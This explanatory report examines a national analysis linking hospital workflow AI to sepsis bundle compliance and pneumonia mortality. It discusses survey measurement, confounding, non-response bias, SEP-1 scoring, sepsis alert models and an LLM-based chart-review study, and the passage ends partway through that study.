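# Workflow AI and patient outcomes in 6,166 US hospitals

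## What did the study of 6,166 hospitals examine and report?

Workflow AI is artificial intelligence that hospitals use to organise or automate their own work, such as routine tasks, scheduling or staffing, rather than to read scans or propose diagnoses. On 14 September 2026 the health news site News-Medical reported a national analysis of workflow AI and patient outcomes in 6,166 US hospitals. Hospitals with certain workflow AI capabilities more often gave sepsis patients every required step of early care, and they had lower death rates among pneumonia patients in the 30 days after admission. The links for robotics were narrower and specific to procedures. The analysis also found that about 114.6 million people, roughly a third of the US population, lived more than 30 minutes from a hospital classified as having AI.

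*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, and 77% used generative AI, which produces text or other content, such as draft clinical notes. A year earlier, 32% had generative AI and another 25% planned to add it, so many more hospitals adopted it than had planned to. It is harder to determine whether patients benefit.

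The sepsis result is a little surprising because much of the research on AI and sepsis concerns programs that check patients' records for early signs of the illness, which scheduling software does not do. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describes one such program that Cooper and colleagues built for a 255-bed community hospital. It used six clinical variables to screen every inpatient in real time. If scheduling software helps sepsis patients, it must do so indirectly, perhaps by keeping enough nurses on shift to draw blood and start antibiotics on time.

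News-Medical's summary of the journal paper gives the direction of the patient results but not their size, which makes them much harder to judge. In a hospital that treats 200 patients with severe sepsis a year, delivering complete care on time "more often" could mean two more patients if the difference associated with workflow AI is one percentage point, or twenty more if it is ten points.

### The hospitals and the data

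The figure of 6,166 is close to the total number of US hospitals. The American Hospital Association (AHA), the hospitals' national trade body, sends them the AHA Annual Survey and a separate AHA IT survey on information technology. In 2025 the IT survey went to 6,175 hospitals. A different study, Liu (2026), *Telehealth Scale and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Tiers Across Clinical and Operational Domains*, combined both surveys for 2024 and included 6,173. So 6,166 looks like the AHA's list with a few hospitals missing, and is unlikely to be the number that answered questions about AI. Of the 4,305 general acute care hospitals that *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* examined in the 2024 Annual Survey, only 2,290 had given a substantive answer to at least one AI question.

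A questionnaire about AI contains no death rates, so researchers must join it with other files to compare the two. They can match hospitals across files because the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that publishes hospital quality measures, gives each hospital a certification number. The private equity analysis used that number to match ownership records with survey answers. Liu used facility identifiers in the same way to add each hospital's finances from federal cost reports. The result is a table with one row per hospital, containing its answers about AI, its size, its spending and any other data the researchers added.

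The News-Medical findings also compare hospitals with hospitals, so they do not show which patients' care involved AI. A hospital might use AI only to schedule its operating theatres and still be counted in the AI group in a comparison of sepsis care in emergency departments. Each comparison also probably includes well under 6,166 hospitals, because CMS publishes no rate for a hospital with too few cases, and a psychiatric hospital has no meaningful pneumonia death rate. The data can also come from different years. Liu paired survey answers for 2024 with financial data for 2023, and a quality score that CMS publishes in one year describes patients from earlier years. If a hospital bought its scheduling tool after those patients went home, the tool cannot have helped them.

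*The great equalizer*, a doctoral dissertation at Drexel University (Johnson, 2026), could be confused with the 6,166-hospital analysis because it also examines hospital AI alongside robotics and uses a 30-minute travel threshold. But Johnson compared 3,143 counties, not hospitals, and looked mainly at access to care, premature death and hospital efficiency. Johnson estimated that about 71% of the population lived within 30 minutes of an AI-enabled hospital. That leaves about 29% farther away, somewhat less than the share implied by the hospital analysis, which put 114.6 million people beyond 30 minutes.

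### The two patient measures

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. The sepsis bundle (the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management Bundle, or SEP-1) is the CMS measure of whether a patient with severe sepsis or septic shock received every required step of early care on time. CMS introduced it in October 2015 (Rhee, Yu and colleagues, 2021, *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*). It is a pass-or-fail process measure (study registration reproduced in Syfrah, 2026), so a patient who received all but one of the steps counts the same as a patient who received none.

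The 30-day pneumonia mortality rate is the CMS estimate of deaths from any cause within 30 days of admission for pneumonia, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

SEP-1 measures what staff did, and a hospital can raise its score through better organisation alone, or even through better record-keeping. Mortality depends on the hospital's care but also on the patient's age, other illnesses and what happens after discharge. It is easier to see how a workflow tool could change SEP-1 compliance than mortality, which is the outcome patients care about. The registration lists SEP-1 compliance as the primary outcome and death in hospital as a secondary one.

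### Association, confounding and adjustment

All the results for patients in the 6,166-hospital analysis are associations, meaning that two things tend to vary together. An association does not by itself show that one thing causes the other. The usual reason is confounding, in which a third factor affects both and so creates the link.

Hospital size alone can make workflow AI look effective, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose large hospitals complete the sepsis bundle for 70% of their patients and small hospitals for 55%, whether or not they use AI. If 80 of 100 hospitals with workflow AI are large, compared with 20 of 100 without it, the AI group averages 67% and the other group 58%. A study would be right to report this nine-point gap, but the gap comes entirely from hospital size, so buying the software would not raise any hospital's completion rate.

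Real hospitals differ along just these lines. Liu sorted the 6,173 hospitals by how much AI they reported for clinical purposes, and the medians for the top group and for the group that reported none (which includes hospitals that left the questions blank) are far apart:

| | No reported clinical AI | High clinical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patient visits a year | 34,170 | 160,370 |
| Operating expenses | $54.1 million | $275.3 million |
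| Expenses per bed | $1.08 million | $1.82 million |
| Share that are teaching hospitals | 2.1% | 13.2% |

The number of video visits a hospital provided was the best predictor of how much AI it reported, better than its size or spending. Liu reads this as a sign of general digital readiness. That readiness is a likely confounder, because a hospital that runs computer systems well may well be good at other things too, including the timed sequence of tests and drugs that SEP-1 requires. Liu groups hospitals by clinical AI, but those that reported more of it also reported more operational AI, which includes tools for staffing and patient flow. AI use also varies by location. In 2023 AHA figures from the St. Louis Fed's *The Use of AI in the Health Care Workplace*, 30.4% of metropolitan hospitals used AI to automate tasks, compared with 11.6% of those in counties that do not border a metropolitan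 area.

Adjustment is the attempt to remove such differences by comparing like with like. In the made-up example it is enough to set large hospitals against large and small against small, and the nine points vanish. With a dozen characteristics the groups become too small for that, so researchers usually fit an equation to all the hospitals at once:

*score = a + b × AI + c × size + d × teaching + … + error*

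Here *AI* is 1 for a hospital that has the capability and 0 for one that lacks it. The computer finds the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that bring the equation's predictions closest to the actual scores. The adjusted difference is *b*, the gap in scores between hospitals with and without AI that are alike in everything else in the equation.

Weighting is another way to make the two groups of counties comparable. Johnson used it, alongside ordinary regression, for the results on premature death. The researcher first estimates how likely each county was to have the technology, given its other traits, and then gives more weight to counties whose actual status was unlikely. For example, a poor rural county that has the technology gets a heavy weight because it represents the many similar counties that lack it. Johnson's version combines the weights with a model of the outcome, and statisticians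 call it "doubly robust" because the answer holds up if either the weights or the outcome model is right.

Neither method can adjust for factors that nobody recorded. Liu acknowledges that the linked files contained no direct measure of digital budgets, vendor contracts, implementation teams or specialised technical staff, so total spending, payroll and teaching status had to serve as rough substitutes. A national study that uses the same files has the same gap, however many variables it adjusts for. A study can also adjust for too much. If an AI tool shortens waits and lets a hospital see more patients, holding patient volume constant removes part of the tool's effect from the estimate.

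### Confidence intervals

Even a well-adjusted difference is an estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range around that estimate that allows for chance. If researchers repeated a study many times and built the interval the same way each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. A study of almost every hospital in the country still needs one, because chance partly determines which patients fall ill in a given year and how they do. When the interval for a difference includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

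*Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning* used 2025 survey data to test whether hospitals use more AI in markets that a few hospitals dominate. The adjusted probability of using generative AI both inside and outside the electronic health record was 6.7 percentage points higher in highly concentrated markets than in the least concentrated ones, with an interval from 0.2 to 13.2. Zero lies just outside that range, so there is probably some difference, but it could be trivial or large. For generative AI use in either setting or both, the difference was 0.2 points, with an interval from −4.9 to 5.2. Concentration may still affect whether a hospital uses the technology at all, since a difference of four points in either direction would also fit the data.

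Treating every hospital as independent tends to make a study's intervals too narrow and links too easy to find. Neighbouring hospitals share patients, labour markets and often owners, so a hundred hospitals in one region provide less information than a hundred scattered across the country. The market concentration analysis allowed for this by grouping hospitals into referral regions when it calculated its margins of error.

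According to the summary of the 6,166-hospital analysis, "certain" workflow capabilities were associated with better results, which suggests that others were not. Testing many capabilities makes it more likely that at least one will appear linked to outcomes by chance. For example, the St. Louis Fed lists five uses of AI in its AHA figures, from automating tasks to scheduling staff. Testing each against two patient measures would make ten comparisons. If none of the ten links were real and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one 95% interval would exclude zero would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Uses of AI that tend to occur in the same hospitals are not independent, so the exact figure would differ, but chance findings would still be a concern.

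Johnson corrects for multiple comparisons by reporting q-values, which estimate the expected share of false positives among all results at least as strong as a given result. The q-value for the link with premature death was 0.06 for AI that automates routine tasks and 0.024 for robotics. Only the robotics result meets the customary cut-off of 0.05, although the estimated link was about twice as large for task automation.

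## What counts as workflow AI, and how is it measured?

Automating routine tasks, the use of AI that Johnson linked with fewer premature deaths, is one of five uses that hospitals have reported in the AHA Annual Survey. Baten, in *How Are US Hospitals Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, lists all five from the 2022 edition:

- predicting patient demand, such as how many people will come to the emergency department on a Monday in January
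- predicting staffing needs, such as how many nurses a ward will want that night
- staff scheduling, which turns those needs into a rota
- automating routine tasks, such as filling in standard forms
- optimising workflow, the vaguest of the five, which could mean anything from the order of operations in a theatre to the route a blood sample takes to the laboratory

All five items are workflow AI, because each concerns how a hospital organises its work and none involves a diagnosis. The 6,166-hospital analysis very probably relies on them, because it covers routine tasks, scheduling and staffing, which closely match these items. It also covers robotics, which Johnson took from the same survey.

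The 2024 edition, which the AHA released in 2026, has a longer grid of clinical and operational uses. Friebel, Arnold and colleagues (2026), in *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals*, describe the grid, and so does Liu:

| | Clinical uses | Operational uses |
|---|---|---|
| Friebel and colleagues | Diagnostics, predictive analytics, decision support, surgery, patient communication, population health management, emergency resource allocation | Revenue cycle management, supply chains, workforce management, patient flow, demand forecasting, operational efficiency |
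| Liu | Diagnosis, decision support, medication administration, direct patient care, surgery with robotic or other assistance, genetic analysis and precision medicine, population health, other | Billing, supplies, staffing and schedules, patient flow and discharge, efficiency, IT or facilities |

The two descriptions differ slightly, although both teams worked from the same edition. Demand forecasting appears only in the list from Friebel and colleagues, and medication administration appears only in Liu's. Neither list includes the automation of routine tasks, but Johnson took a measure of it from the 2024 survey, so the AHA probably kept the five older items alongside the grid.

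Most of the operational column is workflow AI. Staffing, patient flow and demand forecasting are clear cases. Billing ("revenue cycle management") and supply ordering also fit the definition, but better billing seems unlikely to affect whether a pneumonia patient survives. Grouping these two uses with staffing would probably weaken the measured link with outcomes. Emergency resource allocation seems to involve organising work too, but Friebel and colleagues count it as clinical. AI for robotic surgery is also clinical, as is software that flags possible sepsis, which falls under predictive analytics or decision support. A hospital could therefore have good sepsis software without using any workflow AI.

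Hospitals rate each use in the 2024 grid on a five-stage scale. Friebel and colleagues name four stages (exploring, pilot or testing, expanding, and full integration), and the remaining, lowest stage is presumably no AI use. Hospitals can also answer "don't know". For the five older items, published figures give only the share of hospitals that use AI for each purpose.

### What a "yes" leaves unknown

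Every hospital that reports using AI for staff scheduling is coded as 1 in the data, however it uses the AI. One hospital might run a program that redraws the nursing schedule for every ward before each shift, while another might have a forecasting feature in its payroll package that an outpatient clinic manager opens once a month. The coding doesn't show which product a hospital bought, which wards it covers, how often staff use it, or how good its forecasts are.

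Differences like these usually make a real effect look smaller. If only the first program helps patients, and half the hospitals that answer "yes" have something like the second, the average benefit in the "yes" group is half the first program's benefit. Some tools may therefore work well even if the link between workflow AI and an outcome is weak, but that link doesn't show a hospital manager which tool to choose.

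Another problem with "automating routine tasks" is that its meaning has probably changed. In 2022 a hospital executive might have taken it to mean software that copies data between systems. By 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 73% of hospitals used AI for ambient documentation, in which a program listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Writing notes is a routine task, so an executive could reasonably answer "yes" because of an AI scribe alone. A study that treats this answer as a sign of better-organised wards would then partly be measuring the use of AI scribes.

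The AHA IT survey's question on who developed a hospital's AI helps a little. Among hospitals with any AI in 2025, 88% had tools from outside companies, 75% had tools from their electronic health record vendor, and 51% had developed some themselves. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* suggests that most of the hospitals with self-developed tools had modified commercial models, for instance by writing their own prompts.

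Researchers then turn the answers into a variable in different ways. Friebel and colleagues count a hospital as an adopter only if it reports full integration in at least one domain, so a hospital with five successful pilots but no full integration counts as a non-adopter. Liu adds up the answers, with up to five points per item, for a maximum of 40 points on the eight clinical items and 30 on the six operational items. Suppose "no use" scores one point and "exploring" scores two. A hospital that is exploring AI in all eight clinical areas, but has not yet used it with patients, then gets 16 points, the same as a hospital that has fully integrated AI in two areas and doesn't use it in the other six.

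How a study defines AI use can change its results. *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning* found a link between concentrated markets and generative AI when it counted only hospitals using it in both settings, but the link was no longer apparent when it counted use in either one. Membership of a hospital system was associated with more AI use under both definitions. A finding about workflow AI would be more convincing if it also held under different definitions, such as "any use" and "full integration".

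### Adoption from 2022 to 2025

Most adoption figures come from the AHA IT survey, which suits workflow AI less well than the Annual Survey does. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) opens with a question about which company supplies the hospital's main electronic health record, and much of the form is about exchanging records between institutions. The AHA addresses the form to chief executives and asks that the person who knows most about health IT complete it. That person may know the record system well but know little about what the nursing department uses to schedule shifts.

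The 2025 form covered 16 uses of AI. Seven were predictive, eight were generative, and clinical decision support could be either. Hospitals with any AI reported about nine of the 16 on average. Some of the uses are administrative:

| Use of AI in 2025 | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Facilitating scheduling | 53% |
| Simplifying or automating billing | 53% |
| Suggesting billing codes from the patient's chart | 45% |
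| Writing requests for insurers' prior approval | 30% |

"Scheduling" here could mean either patients' appointments or nurses' shifts. None of the 16 uses concerns staffing needs, patient demand or the movement of patients through the hospital, the uses most likely to affect care on a busy ward. Some researchers link the two questionnaires, as Huang did to study machine learning inside health record systems.

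In the IT survey, the share of hospitals that used predictive AI within the electronic health record rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The 81% figure for 2025 is not comparable because it covers predictive or generative AI, inside or outside the health record, and so includes hospitals whose only AI is a scribe.

The 2025 figure closest to the earlier ones is 57%, the share of hospitals with predictive AI inside the record. At face value, that is a fall of 14 points in a year when hospitals were adopting AI faster than they had planned. A change in the questions or in which hospitals answered is a likelier explanation than a real decline of that size. The 2025 data are also slightly inconsistent. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* puts overall use of predictive AI at 66% in its text and 69% in its table, while 70% of hospitals reported using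 it to forecast inpatients' risks. More hospitals reported that single use (1,622) than reported having predictive AI at all (1,605). These figures are survey answers, and nobody has checked them against the hospitals' software.

The Annual Survey gives much lower numbers:

| Year of data | Survey | What counted as AI | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Annual Survey (Baten) | Any of the five workflow uses | 18.7% |
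| 2023 | IT survey | Predictive AI inside the health record | 66% |
| 2024 | IT survey | Predictive AI inside the health record | 71% |
| 2024 | Annual Survey (Friebel and colleagues) | Full integration in any clinical or operational domain | 32.7% of those that answered |
| 2024 | Annual Survey (Friebel and colleagues) | Full integration in an operational domain | 13.1% of those that answered |
| 2025 | IT survey | Any predictive or generative AI | 81% |

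Depending on the measure, 71%, 33% or 13% of US hospitals used AI in 2024. The 13% figure is the most relevant to workflow AI, but it represents only 289 hospitals. If the 6,166-hospital analysis set its threshold that high, its workflow group would be small and its estimates imprecise. A lower threshold would make the group larger but would include hospitals that had barely started using AI.

Baten's 18.7% represents 1,107 hospitals out of about 5,900, nearly every hospital in the country. Far fewer normally answer the AI questions. Aydin, Agac and colleagues (2026) used the same 2022 survey to compare hospitals by their level of AI adoption, and their sample was 2,979. If roughly that many hospitals answered, adoption among them was about 37%, twice the published figure. The difference would come entirely from whether the total includes hospitals that gave no answer.

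### Blank answers

According to the St. Louis Fed, 2,881 of 6,390 hospitals (45.1%) answered the AI items in the Annual Survey in 2023. The rate was higher in 2024, at 53.2% of the general acute care hospitals that Friebel and colleagues examined. The 2025 IT survey had a response rate of 55%, which must refer to non-federal acute care hospitals, because the 2,351 hospitals that replied are only 38% of the 6,175 that received the form.

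About half of hospitals give no usable answer about AI, and researchers must decide how to treat them. Friebel and colleagues treated blanks and "don't know" as missing and left hospitals that did not answer out of their main analysis. Liu kept them in, and put hospitals that left all the clinical items blank in the lowest clinical tier with those whose answers added up to zero. That tier holds 3,441 of the 6,173 hospitals (55.7%) and has a median score of zero. Liu combined the two groups because the data do not reliably separate hospitals without AI from hospitals that did not report it, and therefore calls the tier "no reported AI adoption".

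The bottom tier probably consists almost entirely of hospitals that did not answer the AI questions. Its 55.7% share is close to the 54.9% of hospitals that left those questions unanswered in 2023. Only 296 of its 3,441 hospitals reported how many video visits they had provided, compared with 86% of hospitals in the two higher tiers, so most of them seem to have skipped other questions too. The scores also suggest that hospitals reporting no AI were placed elsewhere. In the low-adoption tier, the lower quartile is 8 points for clinical AI and 6 for operational AI. A hospital would get exactly those totals by giving the lowest answer to all eight clinical and all six operational items, if each such answer earned one point. If Liu scored the answers that way, many hospitals that reported no AI are in the "low" tier, and the contrast between the bottom and top tiers is largely between hospitals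 that did not answer the questions and hospitals that use a lot of AI.

It is unclear whether the analysis of patient outcomes in 6,166 hospitals excluded hospitals that did not answer the AI questions or counted them as having no AI. Excluding them would have left about 3,000 hospitals, so the total of 6,166 suggests either that blanks counted as "no" or that 6,166 was the starting list and the comparisons used far fewer hospitals. The travel-time analysis probably counted them as having no AI, because calculating who lives within 30 minutes of an AI-enabled hospital requires classifying every hospital, and one that never answered can hardly be classified as having AI. Some of the 114.6 million people counted as living more than 30 minutes from an AI-enabled hospital may therefore live close to one that has AI but did not report it.

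A hypothetical example shows how counting blanks as "no" affects a comparison of outcomes. Suppose that 60% of the 6,166 hospitals have workflow AI, that half of the hospitals answer, all accurately, and that 60% of those that answer have it.

| | Has AI | Has no AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 1,850 | 1,233 | 3,083 |
| Left blank | 1,850 | 1,233 | 3,083 |

Only the 1,850 hospitals that answered "yes" go into the AI group, so measured adoption is 30%, half the true level. The other 4,316 go into the "no AI" group, although 1,850 of them, about 43%, do have AI. Suppose that hospitals with AI complete the sepsis bundle for 61% of patients and hospitals without it for 60%. The AI group averages 61%, but the "no AI" group averages 60.43% because it includes hospitals with AI. The measured difference is therefore 0.57 points, although the true difference is 1 point.

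In general, if *a* is the share of hospitals with AI and *r* the share that answer,

*measured difference = true difference × (1 − a) / (1 − a × r)*

The measured difference shrinks more as AI spreads. If half of hospitals answered, a true 1-point difference would be measured as 0.93 points if 13% of hospitals had the technology, and as 0.33 points if 80% did. Blanks would therefore shrink the difference only slightly in a study of fully integrated operational AI in 2024, but much more in a study of "any AI" in 2025.

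The error described so far makes any link look smaller, so a researcher who found one could argue that the real link is larger. That argument assumes that hospitals that don't answer the survey are just as good as those that do, which is doubtful. A hospital short of administrative staff may skip a long questionnaire and also document sepsis care badly, which lowers its SEP-1 score. Response rates also vary with ownership. In the 2024 data, 57.7% of not-for-profit hospitals (a group that includes government ones) answered the AI questions, compared with 31.3% of hospitals owned by private equity firms and 25.2% of other for-profit hospitals.

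Suppose, in the same example, that non-responding hospitals complete the bundle 2 points less often than the others, whether or not they have AI. Every hospital in the AI group responded, but 71% of the "no AI" group did not, which lowers that group's average by 1.43 points. The measured difference is now 2 points, twice the true one. If AI had no effect, the measured gap would still be 1.43 points in AI's favour. If non-responding hospitals were instead 2 points better than the rest, hospitals with AI would appear to do worse by 0.86 points. A modest difference in quality between hospitals that respond and those that do not is enough to outweigh the effect being measured. Adjusting for size or ownership removes only the part of that difference that those traits explain.

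Counting blank answers as "no" can distort comparisons between hospitals, as Friebel and colleagues found. Among hospitals that answered, adoption was nearly the same under private equity ownership (31.4%) as in the not-for-profit group (34.0%). Counting every blank as "no" lowers those figures to 9.8% and 19.6%, which makes private equity hospitals appear half as likely to have AI. When the researchers recoded the blanks as "no" in their adjusted analysis, private equity hospitals again came out lower, and they attributed the change to the difference in response rates.

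Johnson used weighting to make counties comparable, and it is also the usual way to correct for non-response. For the 2025 IT survey, researchers gave more weight to hospitals whose size, ownership, region and other traits made them unlikely to respond. If one in four hospitals of some type replies, each reply counts for four. This works only if the hospitals that didn't reply resemble those of the same type that did. If small rural hospitals with AI projects were more likely to reply than those without, for example, the 81% figure would be too high even after weighting. A simpler check for the 6,166-hospital analysis would be to repeat the comparison using only the hospitals that answered the AI questions and see whether the links with sepsis care and pneumonia deaths remain.

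## Does workflow AI go with better sepsis care?

At least 1.7 million US adults develop sepsis each year and about 350,000 die, according to Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates cited in HospiMedica's *AI system enables real time sepsis quality assessment and improves adherence*. Any infection can lead to sepsis, from pneumonia to an infected cut. In severe sepsis at least one organ is failing, and in septic shock the patient's blood pressure is dangerously low or the tissues are short of oxygen. Doctors have to start treatment within hours, usually before they know which microbe caused the infection, and SEP-1 sets deadlines for the main steps.

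### How SEP-1 scores a case

The clock starts at "time zero", which for severe sepsis is the moment when the patient's record contains three things, all within six hours of each other: a clinician's note of a suspected infection, at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body (such as a temperature above 38.3°C and a pulse above 90), and a sign of organ failure (such as a systolic blood pressure below 90). The clock also starts if a clinician writes that the patient has severe sepsis. Septic shock has a separate clock, which starts when blood pressure stays low after fluids, or when lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, reaches 4 millimoles per litre.

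| Step | Who needs it | Due within |
|---|---|---|
| Measure lactate | Everyone | 3 hours |
| Take blood cultures, before antibiotics | Everyone | 3 hours |
| Give broad-spectrum antibiotics | Everyone | 3 hours |
| Give 30 mL of salt solution per kg of body weight | Patients with low blood pressure or lactate of 4 or more | 3 hours |
| Measure lactate again | Patients whose first result was above 2 | 6 hours |
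| Start vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure | Patients whose pressure stays low after fluids | 6 hours |

CMS has also required staff to re-examine the circulation of some patients in shock.

Take a hypothetical patient who weighs 70 kg:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:10 | She arrives at the emergency department, coughing and confused |
| 13:25 | A nurse records a temperature of 38.9°C and a pulse of 112 |
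| 13:40 | A physician notes "probable pneumonia" and orders blood tests |
| 14:20 | The laboratory reports a lactate of 4.6, which is time zero for both severe sepsis and shock |
| 14:35 | A nurse takes blood cultures |
| 14:50 | She receives her first antibiotic |
| 15:10 | A nurse starts 2,100 mL of fluid (30 × 70), and her blood pressure holds |
| 20:20 | The six-hour deadline passes without a second lactate test |
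| 20:45 | A nurse on the next shift takes the sample |

The patient received antibiotics half an hour after time zero, but the case fails because the second lactate test was 25 minutes late. The idea of a bundle comes from early sepsis programmes that combined several timed steps and reported better outcomes.

All-or-nothing scoring keeps completion rates low. If a patient needs all six steps, and staff complete each one 90% of the time independently of the others, they complete the bundle for 0.9⁶, or 53%, of such patients. Raising every step to 95% would lift completion to 74%. Giving every patient the second lactate test, with the other steps still at 90%, would lift it to 59%. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reports that the actual average across hospitals is about 49%.

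Scores also depend on who reads the chart. The same review describes a study across three hospitals in which reviewers agreed on time zero in only 36% of cases. If a reviewer used the time the physician signed the note, say 14:50, instead of the time the physician began it, the six-hour deadline for the patient above would move to 20:50 and her care would pass.

### The size of the link

News-Medical linked the sepsis result to "certain" workflow capabilities but did not report an effect size or confidence interval, so any estimate of what the result might mean for patients must use hypothetical values.

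Each percentage point of difference would mean ten extra completed cases per 1,000. Studies of pass-or-fail outcomes often report an odds ratio instead, which is the odds of passing (passes divided by failures) in one group divided by the odds in another. From the national average of 49%, an odds ratio of 1.10 would mean 24 extra completed cases per 1,000, and 1.25 would mean 56.

A programme aimed at sepsis gives a rough upper limit for the effect of workflow AI. Gaieski and others followed five emergency departments that introduced automated monitoring, nurse navigators and remote consultations with specialists. Completion rose from 68.4% to 78.3%, or 99 more completed cases per 1,000. General scheduling software would probably do much less, so an increase in the low tens per 1,000 seems more plausible than one near 100.

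Differences in hospital size could hide a benefit from AI in an unadjusted comparison. Large hospitals use more AI, but a nationwide study in the same review found that large and teaching hospitals were less likely to complete SEP-1. This may partly explain why an earlier national study, described in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, found a trend in the opposite direction on sepsis among AI-using hospitals. Other differences could favour AI users, such as the strength of the sepsis programmes that the CDC surveyed at 5,430 hospitals for *Hospital Sepsis Management and Practices*.

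AI could raise completion rates for sepsis care by helping staff recognise sepsis sooner, prompting them about overdue steps, freeing their time, or checking charts fast enough for physicians to learn from the results. Only the last two are clearly uses of workflow AI. Programs that recognise sepsis are predictive AI, but many hospitals with scheduling software probably also have one, which could account for some of the link between workflow AI and better sepsis care.

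### Sepsis alerts

An alert helps with SEP-1 only if it arrives early enough, and one that arrives before time zero gives staff a head start on the three-hour steps. A clinician interviewed for *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) said that a team relying on its sepsis tool in the emergency department would usually diagnose sepsis three to four hours later than staff did on their own. By then the antibiotics could already be overdue. Hospital policy still required staff to respond to every alert and explain in a note any they dismissed, even when they had already treated the patient, and all the participants ended up ignoring the tool.

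The best-known failure is the original Epic Sepsis Model, which the records company Epic supplied to hundreds of hospitals. A large academic health system tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations and published the results in 2021. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, compares those results with Epic's own. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the health system measured 0.63.

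According to *Bending the patient safety curve*, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or two thirds, at the alert threshold tested. Alerts were most likely to help patients whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics, but these were only 7% of the 2,552.

Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, applied it to records from 85,160 patient encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals and found an AUC of 0.826. This result is not strictly comparable with the 2021 one, because the study used a different patient population and tested predictions of sepsis within the next eight hours. Even so, the 2021 result is a poor guide to the performance of the version hospitals can buy now.

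Results have been better where an alert goes to someone whose job is to act on it. At one hospital system, a program called Sepsis Watch sends warnings to a rapid response nurse, who reviews the patient and calls in doctors if needed. Patients there received antibiotics sooner after the program began. The trade magazine Practical Patient Care credits Healcisio's sepsis tool with a 17% reduction in sepsis deaths and an improvement of nearly 10% in SEP-1 completion. If the second figure is a relative change, a hospital that starts at 50% completion would gain about five percentage points.

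Another recent example covers all deteriorating patients, not only those with sepsis. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, connected Epic's deterioration score to its rapid response teams, so that the team was called automatically when a patient's score was high. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that deaths were 18% lower with the system. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes the result as an association and adds that the teams responded to more calls. Hospitals that want the same result would need enough staff to answer the extra calls.

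Prompts for overdue steps are simpler. A timer could have reminded the nurse in the example about the second lactate test, which was one of two steps, along with fluids, on which performance varied substantially in a network of emergency departments. But the timer would have to start from the correct time zero. AI might help identify it by reading clinicians' notes for the first mention of infection, although it would face the same ambiguities that lead human reviewers to disagree.

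### Staff time

Chan and colleagues used a simulation to show that better staffing could make a sepsis alert more useful. At NewYork-Presbyterian, a physician assistant covers about 200 patients a shift and can check only some of them. The researchers assumed that a flagged patient has a 60% chance of prompting a request for a check and an unflagged one a 10% chance, for example because a nurse is worried. If there are more requests than the assistant can handle, the simulation chooses at random which of those patients are seen.

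The effect of flagging more patients follows from these assumptions and the detection rates in the study:

| | Flag the riskiest 20% | Flag the riskiest 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients flagged | 66% | 78% |
| Checks requested per shift | 40 | 60 |
| Sepsis patients checked, if the assistant can do 20 checks | 22% | 16% |
| Sepsis patients checked, if the assistant can do 60 checks | 43% | 49% |

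With 20 checks available, the more sensitive setting flags more patients with sepsis, but fewer sepsis patients are seen because false alarms take up the assistant's time. With 60 checks, more sepsis patients are seen under the more sensitive setting. In the full simulation, the fixed settings achieved up to 40% less than the best setting. A hospital would need about 67% more staff capacity to make up a 40% loss. A model with a lower AUC (0.806) also outperformed Epic's by up to 22.8% when capacity was tight, because it was better at identifying sepsis among the patients with the highest scores.

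Software that puts an extra nurse on a busy ward could therefore raise the number of patients treated on time without any change to the alert. This is the best argument that workflow AI really affects SEP-1. But it is based on a simulation, and some of the inputs came from a clinician. The simulation also models staff capacity without testing whether scheduling software increases it.

The measured time savings from AI scribes are modest. Microsoft advertised that its scribe saved five minutes per patient. In a study of 99 clinicians, documentation time fell by about 46 seconds per patient, while after-hours work on records increased. A randomised trial with 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles found that one scribe cut time on notes by 9.5% and that Microsoft's had no clear effect. Physicians used the tools in only about a third of visits.

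A physician who saves 46 seconds per patient and sees 20 patients in a shift gains about 15 minutes. That could be enough to see a patient with sepsis sooner, but it may not speed up blood draws or antibiotics, which nurses usually handle.

### A randomised trial of AI chart review

The strongest evidence that AI can raise SEP-1 completion comes from Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*. They tested a program that checks charts. This is workflow AI because it automates a routine task. Scoring a case for SEP-1 takes 63 steps, and hospitals normally score only a sample. The University of California, San Diego (UCSD) health system reports 20 cases a month to CMS, about four months after the patients go home, when a physician is unlikely to remember the case. Such a small sample also makes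 the scores imprecise. If a hospital scores 240 cases in a year and its true completion rate is 50%, its score could easily be six percentage points too high or too low.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, to score every eligible case when the patient left. To reduce errors, they had the model score each case three times and used the majority answer. Three experts then reviewed these answers and agreed with them in 92% of cases.

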